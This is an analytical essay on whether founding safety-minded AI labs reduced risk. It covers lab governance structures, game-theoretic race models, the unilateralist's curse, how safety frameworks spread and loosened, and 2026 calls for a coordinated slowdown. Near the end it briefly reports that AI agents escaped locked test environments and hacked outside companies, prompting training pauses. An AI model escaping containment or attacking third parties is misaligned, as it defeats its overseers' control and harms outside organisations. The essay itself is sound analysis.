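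Other parts of the structure also suggest that Anthropic planned carefully for hostile outsiders and for its founders' departure, but put fewer obstacles in the founders' way while they are there. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes a board committee on safety and risk made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from some stock exchange rules, so the company could put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. Once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make a sudden takeover harder.

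Having votes doesn't free them from commercial pressure, either. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more strain on the structure. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the offering. Shareholders can't order Anthropic to release a model, but with those bills the company can't easily do without the revenue from one. Anthropic told investors that its structure might lead to decisions against their financial interests. A long pause would be the hardest such decision to afford, and the trust has no money to fund one.

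### Safe Superintelligence: the founders' word

Reuters reported in 2024 that SSI had a regular for-profit structure, unlike OpenAI. The company has announced no trust, independent safety board or safety framework. It hasn't published the rights it gave investors, so it is unclear whether they could replace Sutskever, block a sale or require the company to release a product.

Sutskever may have drawn this lesson from 2023, when he helped use an elaborate structure and saw it fail. A plain company avoids a fight between a board with legal power and a staff with practical power. But SSI's promise then depends almost entirely on his character and bargaining position. Nothing publicly known about the company's structure would have stopped him from accepting Meta's offer in 2025.

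### Has any structure stopped a lab?

As far as is publicly known, no board, trust or policy has stopped one of these labs from training or releasing a model that its leaders and funders both wanted. Anthropic added protections in 2025 because its framework required them. OpenAI's board removed a chief executive whom the funders wanted, but couldn't keep him out. Some successful restraint may be invisible, because a leader who expects a veto might never make the proposal. But if that happens often, the labs have good reason to publish examples.

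| Structure | Who could say no | Who could overrule or replace them | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's safety board | Its members | Google, in practice | First meeting, 2015 | No further meeting known |
| DeepMind's proposed board of nine | Independents holding the balance | Never settled | Talks with Google, 2015–2019 | Google refused |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | The directors | Nobody by law; staff and Microsoft in practice | Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Gave way in four days |
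| Charity law at OpenAI | Two attorneys general | Courts | Plan to end nonprofit control, 2024–2025 | Control stayed with the nonprofit, in a looser form |
| Anthropic's safety framework | Anthropic's board | The same board | Competition and uncertain tests, 2026 | Unilateral pause removed |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees, through directors | Founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads it | No open conflict | Untested |
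| SSI's ordinary company form | Its leaders | Unknown | Meta's offer, 2025 | Sutskever refused |

The attorneys general came closest to succeeding. They prevented a change in control of OpenAI that its leaders and investors had openly wanted. They didn't stop a dangerous model, and they allowed OpenAI to become a much more ordinary company. But they achieved more than any director did, because OpenAI neither paid nor appointed them. They also didn't need the staff's cooperation, so Microsoft could not defeat them by offering everyone a job. The directors of 2023 could see more of what happened inside the company, but they depended on employees who could leave.

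This suggests that a veto is best held outside the lab, by a regulator or court whose legal power over the lab doesn't depend on its staff or share price. An external veto would also apply to labs whose founders never worried about safety. But it doesn't require a worried founder to start a lab, so the more labs depend on external vetoes for safety, the less their own structures add to the case for founding them.

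### Should a lab keep a rule it now thinks is wrong?

Defenders of the changes reply that nobody can write good rules for a technology years before it exists. A lab that keeps such early rules may spend months guarding against a minor danger while neglecting one that nobody had foreseen, or stop work over a test result that turns out to mean very little.

If a court had held OpenAI to its early promise of openness, the lab would have had to publish even the research that Sutskever wanted to keep private as AGI approached. If misuse is a real danger, a perfectly binding structure would have held OpenAI to the wrong commitment.

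Anthropic's framework had a similar problem. In 2023 its researchers had to choose thresholds for models they had never seen, and the company later found that many results didn't clearly show whether a model had crossed them. A sensible policy has to let people correct its thresholds as they learn more.

But this supports changing a rule when the evidence about danger changes, and gives much less support to changing one because obeying it has become a burden. Leaders under pressure will find it hard to tell these reasons apart. OpenAI's leaders could sincerely believe that the nonprofit had outlived its usefulness while investors were offering money to end its control. Anthropic's leaders could also be sincere in thinking a pause would do no good, when pausing would have meant losing their position in the race.

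A lab can revise its safety rules in light of new evidence without leaving the decision to the people with the most to gain. It could let the thresholds change but fix who must approve amendments, and require a delay between announcing a weaker rule and using it. At Anthropic, this would mean letting the trustees reject changes to the safety framework, rather than only advise on them, and preventing founders and employees from voting to remove that power. The trustees might well have accepted the company's reasons in February 2026, but Anthropic would have needed their approval.

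## What one more careful competitor does to a race, in theory

Even a lab that keeps its promises may make its rivals hurry. Simple arithmetic shows how much extra haste a careful lab can cause before it does more harm than good.

### A test for entry

Suppose that whichever lab finishes first decides how things turn out. Let r0 be the chance of disaster if the new lab never exists. If it does exist, let q be the chance that it finishes first, rN the risk if it wins, and rI the risk if one of the incumbents wins instead. Founding the lab makes disaster less likely only if

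q·rN + (1 − q)·rI < r0

Suppose the risk is 20% without the new lab. The new lab has a 25% chance of winning and would run a risk of only 10%, so it contributes 2.5 percentage points to the total. That leaves 17.5 points for the incumbents, who win 75% of the time, so their risk can rise to about 23.3% before the benefit of adding the new lab disappears.

Now suppose that competition pushes the new lab's risk up to 18%. It is still more careful than the incumbents were, but the incumbents' break-even risk falls to about 20.7%, so almost any added haste among them cancels the gain.

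In general, the new lab's entry avoids increasing overall risk only if it raises the incumbents' risk by at most q/(1 − q) times the new lab's safety advantage, r0 − rN. If the new lab has a 25% chance of winning, the limit is a third of its advantage. If it has a 5% chance, the limit is a nineteenth, so a lab that is ten percentage points safer can add only about half a point to its rivals' risk.

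A small lab can still do a lot of good if it makes its rivals more careful, as Anthropic hopes to do with its race to the top. If the incumbents' risk fell from 20% to 18%, the world would be safer even if the new lab's own risk were nearly 26%. Unless a lab is very likely to win, its effect on other labs matters more than how careful it is itself.

Founders can easily misuse the test by estimating rN as if their lab would be working under today's conditions. But if their entry brings AGI forward by two years, safety researchers everywhere have two fewer years to work, and both rN and rI go up. The incumbents' risk will also rise if the new lab hires away their most careful staff.

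The test also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If an incumbent with a 20% risk and an entrant with a 10% risk both build dangerous systems, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 28%. The incumbent's risk would have to fall to about 11% to bring the combined risk back to 20%.

### Racing to the Precipice

The hardest number to estimate is how much the incumbents would hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of teams that can trade safety for speed:

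1. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders, who feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, probably had an e closer to 1.

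The model settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains a better chance of winning, which is worth more when enmity is high. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n with n teams. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

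Adding teams makes this worse because each team is less likely to win, so it suffers less often from its own carelessness, while a small lead is worth as much as before. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Enmity matters just as much, since halving it would reduce the two-team figure from 50% to zero. A founder who starts a new lab because the old one's leaders seem dangerous adds a team to the race and probably some enmity too.

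Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own skill, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What teams know | Skill matters little (μ = 1): 2 teams | 5 teams | Skill matters a lot (μ = 5): 2 teams | 5 teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
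| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams reduce the danger only when each team knows just its own skill and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. But at this level of enmity, going from two teams to five helps only once the chance of disaster has fallen to about 5%, so the result gives little support to someone who wants to found a lab because the danger is high.

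The model's oddest result is that the race is safest when competitors know the least about where they stand, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. The result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* presents a later model in which a small lead need not decide the race. In that model, competitors compete less if they learn they are far apart and more if they learn they are close.

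### Adding a careful team

Every team in the 2013 model has the same values, so none of them is a careful newcomer. The model can include one with a little more calculation. In this version, two incumbents don't know anyone's skill, and μ and e are both 1. A third team joins and commits in advance to a fixed safety level, and the incumbents choose their best response.

| Third team | Incumbents' safety level | Chance the third team wins | Chance of disaster |
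| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | – | 50% |
| Like the incumbents | 0.33 | 33% | 67% |
| Fairly careful (0.7) | 0.43 | 13% | 53% |
| Completely safe (1.0) | 0.48 | 4% | 50% |

The fairly careful team makes the world slightly more dangerous, even though its risk is 30%, compared with 50% for the incumbents. It rarely wins, and the incumbents respond to it by taking fewer precautions. The completely safe team barely changes the danger, because its precautions leave it almost no chance of winning.

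But if another team like the incumbents was going to join anyway, and the careful team takes its place, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 53%. Founders' usual premise, that somebody will build AGI anyway, is therefore too weak. They also need to believe that a less careful lab would have taken their place.

These figures come from one version of a very simple model, in which every precaution slows a team down. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition to release better models has given labs strong incentives to build better alignment tools. If that is right, some safety work adds to a team's score. As with Anthropic's race to the top, this is most plausible for safety that customers notice.

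### Do rivals slow down when one lab does?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers the best theoretical support for a careful newcomer. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely. Once there are enough firms, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. A disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

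However, the economists also find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work. The economists see merit in a government-backed project that would put safety first, partly because it might encourage private labs to be more careful.

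This helps the founders' case, with two qualifications. First, a new lab has to make up for the harm of adding a competitor, while a company already in the race can commit to caution without adding one. Second, rivals have to believe the commitment. A public project may be able to convince them if it doesn't need to win customers or repay investors. A private lab that needs billions of dollars for computers will find that harder, especially after Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

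Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about how far caution spreads. Each lab in this model chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize, but it counts only its own share of the danger it creates for everyone. Gan's numbers are a scenario, with three labs and a 75% chance of catastrophe, and are not meant as estimates. They show how the pieces fit together:

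- With two labs, each spends 11% of its computing power on research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three it is 50% and 75%, and with four it is 95% and 81%.
- If one of the three labs almost stops its research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.
- If a common rule holds all three to the same near-stop, the chance falls to 6%.

One lab's restraint therefore helps, but it achieves only 27% of what a rule restraining every lab would. The restrained lab in this calculation was already in the race, so the result is stronger evidence for caution by an existing lab than for starting a careful new one.

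A smaller act of restraint may not slow the other labs, and it becomes less likely to as the number of labs grows. In Gan's model, two equal labs always respond to a little restraint by slowing down. Three do so only if the prize is more than three times what each lab is worth without it, and five only if it is more than fifteen times. With a smaller prize, they speed up.

In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. A lab that speeds everyone up leaves less time for that research, so it can do great harm even if its own system is safe. A lab that makes safety research more productive helps, but its rivals respond to the lower risk by going faster. If safety research were 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% once the labs sped up.

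Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while knowledge of how to make AI safe grows at a fixed rate. If the danger of getting ahead of that knowledge is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Even in the cautious outcome, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, so caution matters most in a leader. This partly supports premise 5, that care is useful only at or near the frontier.

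Secrecy makes waiting harder to sustain here, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The 2013 model implies the opposite, but its teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to what they see. Real labs can respond, so the case for openness about their strongest internal AI systems looks better than the 2013 model suggests.

Hassabis compared the race to a prisoners' dilemma, but *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, argues that racing isn't always the better choice. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and racing has more than a 10% chance of causing it, neither side wants to race alone. Each would be willing to stop if it were sure the other would, but an extra lab makes that assurance harder to get. If each lab has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two labs and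 73% with three.

These models all assume that competitors calculate their interests well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) watched 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and being ahead tended to make them more careful.

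This suggests that both caution and haste can spread, and that a new lab, which starts behind, will be under the most pressure to cut corners. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis after their two preregistered hypotheses failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless lab endangers everyone.

### The unilateralist's curse

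Founders who apply the entry test honestly can still get the numbers wrong, and one group's mistake is enough to start a lab. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why this is likely when many people could act alone. Suppose several groups are each considering an action that would affect everyone. All of them want only the common good, and their judgements are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. If each group acts on its own judgement, the most hopeful group decides for everyone.

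If each of N groups has an independent chance p of wrongly concluding that a harmful project is good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose that founding a new AI lab would do more harm than good, and that five groups each have a 10% chance of thinking otherwise. Even if none of them is greedy or reckless, the chance that at least one founds a lab is about 41%. With twenty groups, it is about 88%.

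One of the paper's historical examples closely resembles the inevitability premise. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might cause an enormously powerful explosion, and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and started Britain's project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

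Would-be founders can correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking what they would think if they knew they were the most optimistic of everyone able to act. In one version of the model, if only one group could act, it should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. If four could, each should wait until its estimate is above zero by one standard deviation of its likely error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to the paper, points out that people who allow for the curse suffer from it much less. But allowing for it is hard when nobody knows how many other groups considered founding a lab and decided against it.

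Another reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted without permission have often greatly benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that their advice would have improved history. They suggest that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier societies were too hostile to new ideas. The objection is strong for most inventions, because people can abandon the failures and keep the successes, but it is much weaker for a technology whose failure might kill everyone.

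The curse fits the founding of an AI lab in some ways. Many people could try it, each needs only a few backers, and a lab that has set off a race can't easily stop it. But the 41% figure depends on the five groups making errors independently, and the founders knew one another, read many of the same arguments and shared investors. If all five groups always made the same mistake, the chance of at least one harmful lab would be only 10%, but there would then be five of them. The average number of harmful labs is 0.5 in both cases.

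The model also assumes that it doesn't matter who acts, contrary to the better-actor premise. It fits the first lab better than the later ones. In 2010 hardly anyone was trying to build AGI, so one mistaken group could have started a race that would otherwise have come later. By 2021 the incumbents were already racing, and Anthropic's founders were deciding whether to add to a danger that existed without them. They could still have been wrong about the effect of one more lab, but the curse is little help in estimating the size of that effect.

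A lab that joins late also makes it harder to agree to slow down. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse too, when any one group can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. An agreement to slow down near AGI, which Hassabis, Altman and Amodei now all say they want in some form, needs that kind of cooperation. If each of five labs has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good agreement, the chance that at least one rejects it is 41%. With a sixth lab, it is 47%.

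## What each new lab did to the speed and caution of its rivals

In the formal models, a new lab does good or harm mainly through how incumbents respond. In practice, incumbents have been responding to new labs since 2015. There is good evidence that new labs made their rivals hurry. The evidence that they made rivals more careful is weaker, but almost nobody has tried to measure either effect.

### OpenAI's first four years

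OpenAI's founding ended Hassabis's hope of gathering the best researchers in one team. Mallaby writes that for people who believed in that plan, it was the Fall, "the moment when the serpent brought evil into the garden". The founding also started a bidding war for researchers.

OpenAI had much less effect on DeepMind's research. Mallaby reports that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence", so they probably felt little pressure to copy it.

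OpenAI probably did little to speed up DeepMind or Google in those years, since it had not yet found anything its rivals wanted to copy. Nobody seems to have estimated the size of the effect.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws

The journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI describes how that changed. In 2017 a team under Dario Amodei began training AI on human preferences, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Amodei then wanted to try the method on language models, and his researchers trained larger and larger ones with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT. In 2019 they produced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

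OpenAI worried that an even larger model could be dangerous. Amodei argued that it should therefore build one as fast as possible but not release it immediately. He thought the lead would give careful people time to make the model safe, much as DeepMind's founders had hoped. Some colleagues wanted to increase the size in smaller steps, but Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, and OpenAI's other leaders agreed. Researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips a lot. The resulting model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind.

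The plan required OpenAI to keep its methods and its model to itself. But in January 2020 it published the scaling laws, in a paper co-written by four of Anthropic's seven future founders, and in June it opened GPT-3 to outside developers. Amodei had not intended such a quick commercial release and apparently felt that Altman had misled him.

DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. At Google, Jeff Dean proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model, and researchers at Facebook asked their bosses for similar resources. But Google's leaders didn't adopt Dean's plan, Facebook's weren't interested, and Chinese companies treated language models as one new project among many. By Hao's account, very large investments began only after ChatGPT.

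### Did Anthropic's founders speed up the field?

Remmelt Ellen, a longtime participant in AI safety and a critic of the labs, argued in 2025 that Anthropic's founders had in effect been "moderate accelerationists" because they enlarged GPT, published their methods, and then started a company that competed on capabilities. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. This is one of very few numerical estimates of the effect, and Ellen says the essay it comes from is not a balanced analysis.

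Ellen disputes the usual reply that somebody else would soon have built such models, arguing that Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, and still didn't commit to scaling it up after seeing GPT-3. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology with such a vague purpose.

These are good points about money, but other companies were moving faster than Ellen suggests. Microsoft had trained a model with 17 billion parameters before GPT-3 came out, and Google announced one with 540 billion in April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT. The estimate of "a few years" therefore looks too high for the research, though it may be about right for the product. This conclusion is uncertain, because some of those models were responses to OpenAI's results.

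Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei on learning from human preferences and later became an Anthropic trustee, has described another defence. If researchers had held back while chips kept improving, someone could later have made a larger, more sudden and more disruptive jump. In hindsight, Christiano thinks this effect was real, and he guesses that it outweighs all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if progress had been slower. Ellen objects that buying chips leads manufacturers to make more of them, so early scaling adds to the later supply. That is a strong objection, particularly as Altman later sought huge investments in new chip factories.

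Much of the disagreement is about what rivals would have done without the new labs. The founders' defenders think rivals would have built large models anyway but might have neglected safety. Ellen thinks rivals would not have built large models so soon, and that they would have adopted the safety techniques anyway because customers and governments would have demanded well-behaved products. Neither side has evidence that should convince the other.

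Most of this also happened before Anthropic existed. It is a stronger argument against people worried about AI's dangers doing frontier work anywhere, including as employees, than against founding Anthropic. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would presumably have kept scaling models there.

### ChatGPT and "wartime"

Anthropic's first clear effect on a rival came from the chatbot it kept private in 2022. According to Mallaby, OpenAI heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch the chatbot, and rushed to release ChatGPT that November. The labs had been fairly cautious about releases until then, but "once ChatGPT had been embraced by consumers, the incentives for gradualism crumbled," Mallaby writes.

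Google's leaders declared a "code red" after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. They merged DeepMind with Google Brain and set the combined lab to work on Gemini, a family of models that would compete with OpenAI's. Five months after ChatGPT's launch, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn".

If Mallaby is right about the rumour, a lab can hold back a product and still hurry its rivals, because they don't know it is holding back. Anthropic could have said publicly that it had no launch planned, though OpenAI might not have believed it.

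The rumour itself probably brought ChatGPT forward by only weeks or months, since OpenAI already had the underlying model. ChatGPT's effect on Google was much larger. Google's leaders had not pooled their computing power in the 29 months since GPT-3 became available, but ChatGPT led them to do so almost at once. Without such a shock, they might have waited much longer, though two labs had working chatbots by late 2022, so a similar shock would probably have come soon anyway. No published estimate seems to separate these effects.

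Anthropic then competed openly. An investor pitch that leaked in April 2023 described a plan to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. In October 2024 Anthropic became the first leading lab to release an agent that could operate a computer for its user. OpenAI released its own browser agent three months later, but it may have been working on one before Anthropic's release. Ellen concedes that none of Anthropic's early releases went far beyond what others had, and that Anthropic released models less recklessly than OpenAI.

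### How safety frameworks spread

The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for a race to the top. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That same month, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. TIME writes that OpenAI and DeepMind "later followed" Anthropic's lead.

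But labs can also adopt similar policies at about the same time because someone is pressing all of them. In autumn 2023 the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park, and Christiano was urging AI developers in general to adopt scaling policies. OpenAI announced in October that it was writing one, about five weeks after Anthropic published its own. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit.

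The timing suggests that Anthropic's example and government pressure both contributed to rival labs' adoption of safety frameworks. Anthropic showed what a framework could look like and that a company could operate under one. Governments gave the other labs a reason to write one and a deadline. Anthropic's example probably influenced the form of its rivals' frameworks more than their decision to adopt them.

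Laws have since become a bigger reason for labs to publish safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic's example has had less effect in China. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its old name, Zhipu, but has never published a framework, and neither have Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

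### How the frameworks loosened

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

Those conditions have some value, and a lab can reasonably argue that its safeguards achieve less once a similar system is available without any. But the clause gives the least careful company in the race some influence over OpenAI's precautions. If every lab adopted a similar clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards, even if the company responsible had never promised anything.

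Ten months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause alone. Its reviewers thought these retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, told the institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the labs' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

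The leading labs loosened their frameworks one after another, much as they had adopted them. Here too they may have copied one another, or they may all have been responding to the same competition. Either way, the promise to pause was the firmest in the original frameworks and the one that did not last. A company can publish a framework, run tests and write reports without falling behind its rivals, but it would fall behind if it paused for long.

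### What the AI Safety Index measures

The index gives the most detailed comparison of the labs' safety practices. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about against fixed standards, weighting each indicator as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall score. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

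| Company | Founded on a safety rationale | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | No | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | No | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | Yes | F | 0.65 | D | F |
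| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The four companies founded on a safety rationale average 1.90, and the other five average 0.77. This is decent evidence for the better-actor premise, at least relative to today's rivals. Meta is the fairest comparison because it is also rich, American and closely watched, and it scores clearly below the top three. But xAI scores about half as much as Meta, so a founder's fear of AI is little guarantee of a high score.

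The margin is also smallest in "existential safety," which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. These labs said they were founded to solve that problem, but none of them earned better than a D+ in the category.

The index has weaknesses. It relies mainly on what companies disclose, so it rewards openness and can't detect a careful lab that discloses little. The institute had to assume that official reports were truthful, and four companies didn't answer its survey. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, also led Anthropic's first funding round, though the outside panel did the grading.

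The race to the top requires the better labs to improve the others. A ranking doesn't show whether they did, so the trend in grades matters more. In the first index, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies D+ or lower, according to *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reached a C, so they may have been catching up with Anthropic, but the indicators and reviewers have also changed. Of the eight companies that the institute graded in both December 2025 and the following summer, only Meta improved, while four got worse and three stayed the same.

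### The calls to slow down together

After weakening their promises to pause alone, the labs began asking for a way to slow down together. In June 2026 Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Amodei had earlier dismissed a pause as impossible, citing foreign adversaries and the trillions of dollars of capital working against it. OpenAI endorsed the option of a joint slowdown at about the same time, and Hassabis said he would support a pause.

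The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers committed the companies to little. They depended on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopping at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to stop first or said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which eventually drew more than 1,300 signatures. Amodei of Anthropic, Sutskever of SSI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed, so senior people at four rival labs were for once asking for the same thing. They wanted the American government to support an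 international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in SmarterX). The tools would be for slowing down if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026), and the signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development on 12 September, a few days after a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said they agreed the same day. But Amodei's request was modest, and he assured readers that "Progress will still seem fast". Karpf points out that Anthropic was meanwhile preparing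 to go public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

### The antitrust suit

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and in June *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that it might prevent a coordinated pause. On 18 September four subscribers to the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

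*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' complaint that the labs want to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination because its signers mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

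The labs say that none of them can safely slow down alone, but the plaintiffs say it would be illegal for them to do so together. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

The suit looks weak, since executives who praise the same essay in public haven't necessarily agreed to do anything. But it could make company lawyers nervous about the detailed talks that a real slowdown would require. A government order to slow down would remove most of the legal risk, which is another reason to want limits imposed from outside the labs.

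### Did anyone slow down?

Before the September essay, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents escaped, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a motor race under a caution flag but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. OpenAI paused again in September after another escape.

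Both labs gave something up by pausing, and some in the industry credited the July statement with the pauses. But both labs were reacting to their own accidents. Steven Adler told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how quickly Anthropic was advancing. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026), METR found that capabilities had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. At double speed, a lab that stops completely for four weeks in a year still makes as much progress as it would have made in 96 weeks at the old rate.

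ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts this finding with Amodei's essay. The contrast is a little unfair, because most of the period METR studied came before September. If a lab began slowing down that month, the change might not be visible by early November. Still, apart from the short pauses, no public evidence shows that the calls have slowed any lab.

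### Weighing speed against caution

Labs have matched their rivals' speed more readily than their caution. They have to respond to a rival's popular product or lose customers, but they can wait to respond to a safety framework. Google reorganised its AI research within five months of ChatGPT's release, whereas Google DeepMind took eight months to match Anthropic's safety framework, even though this was far less work.

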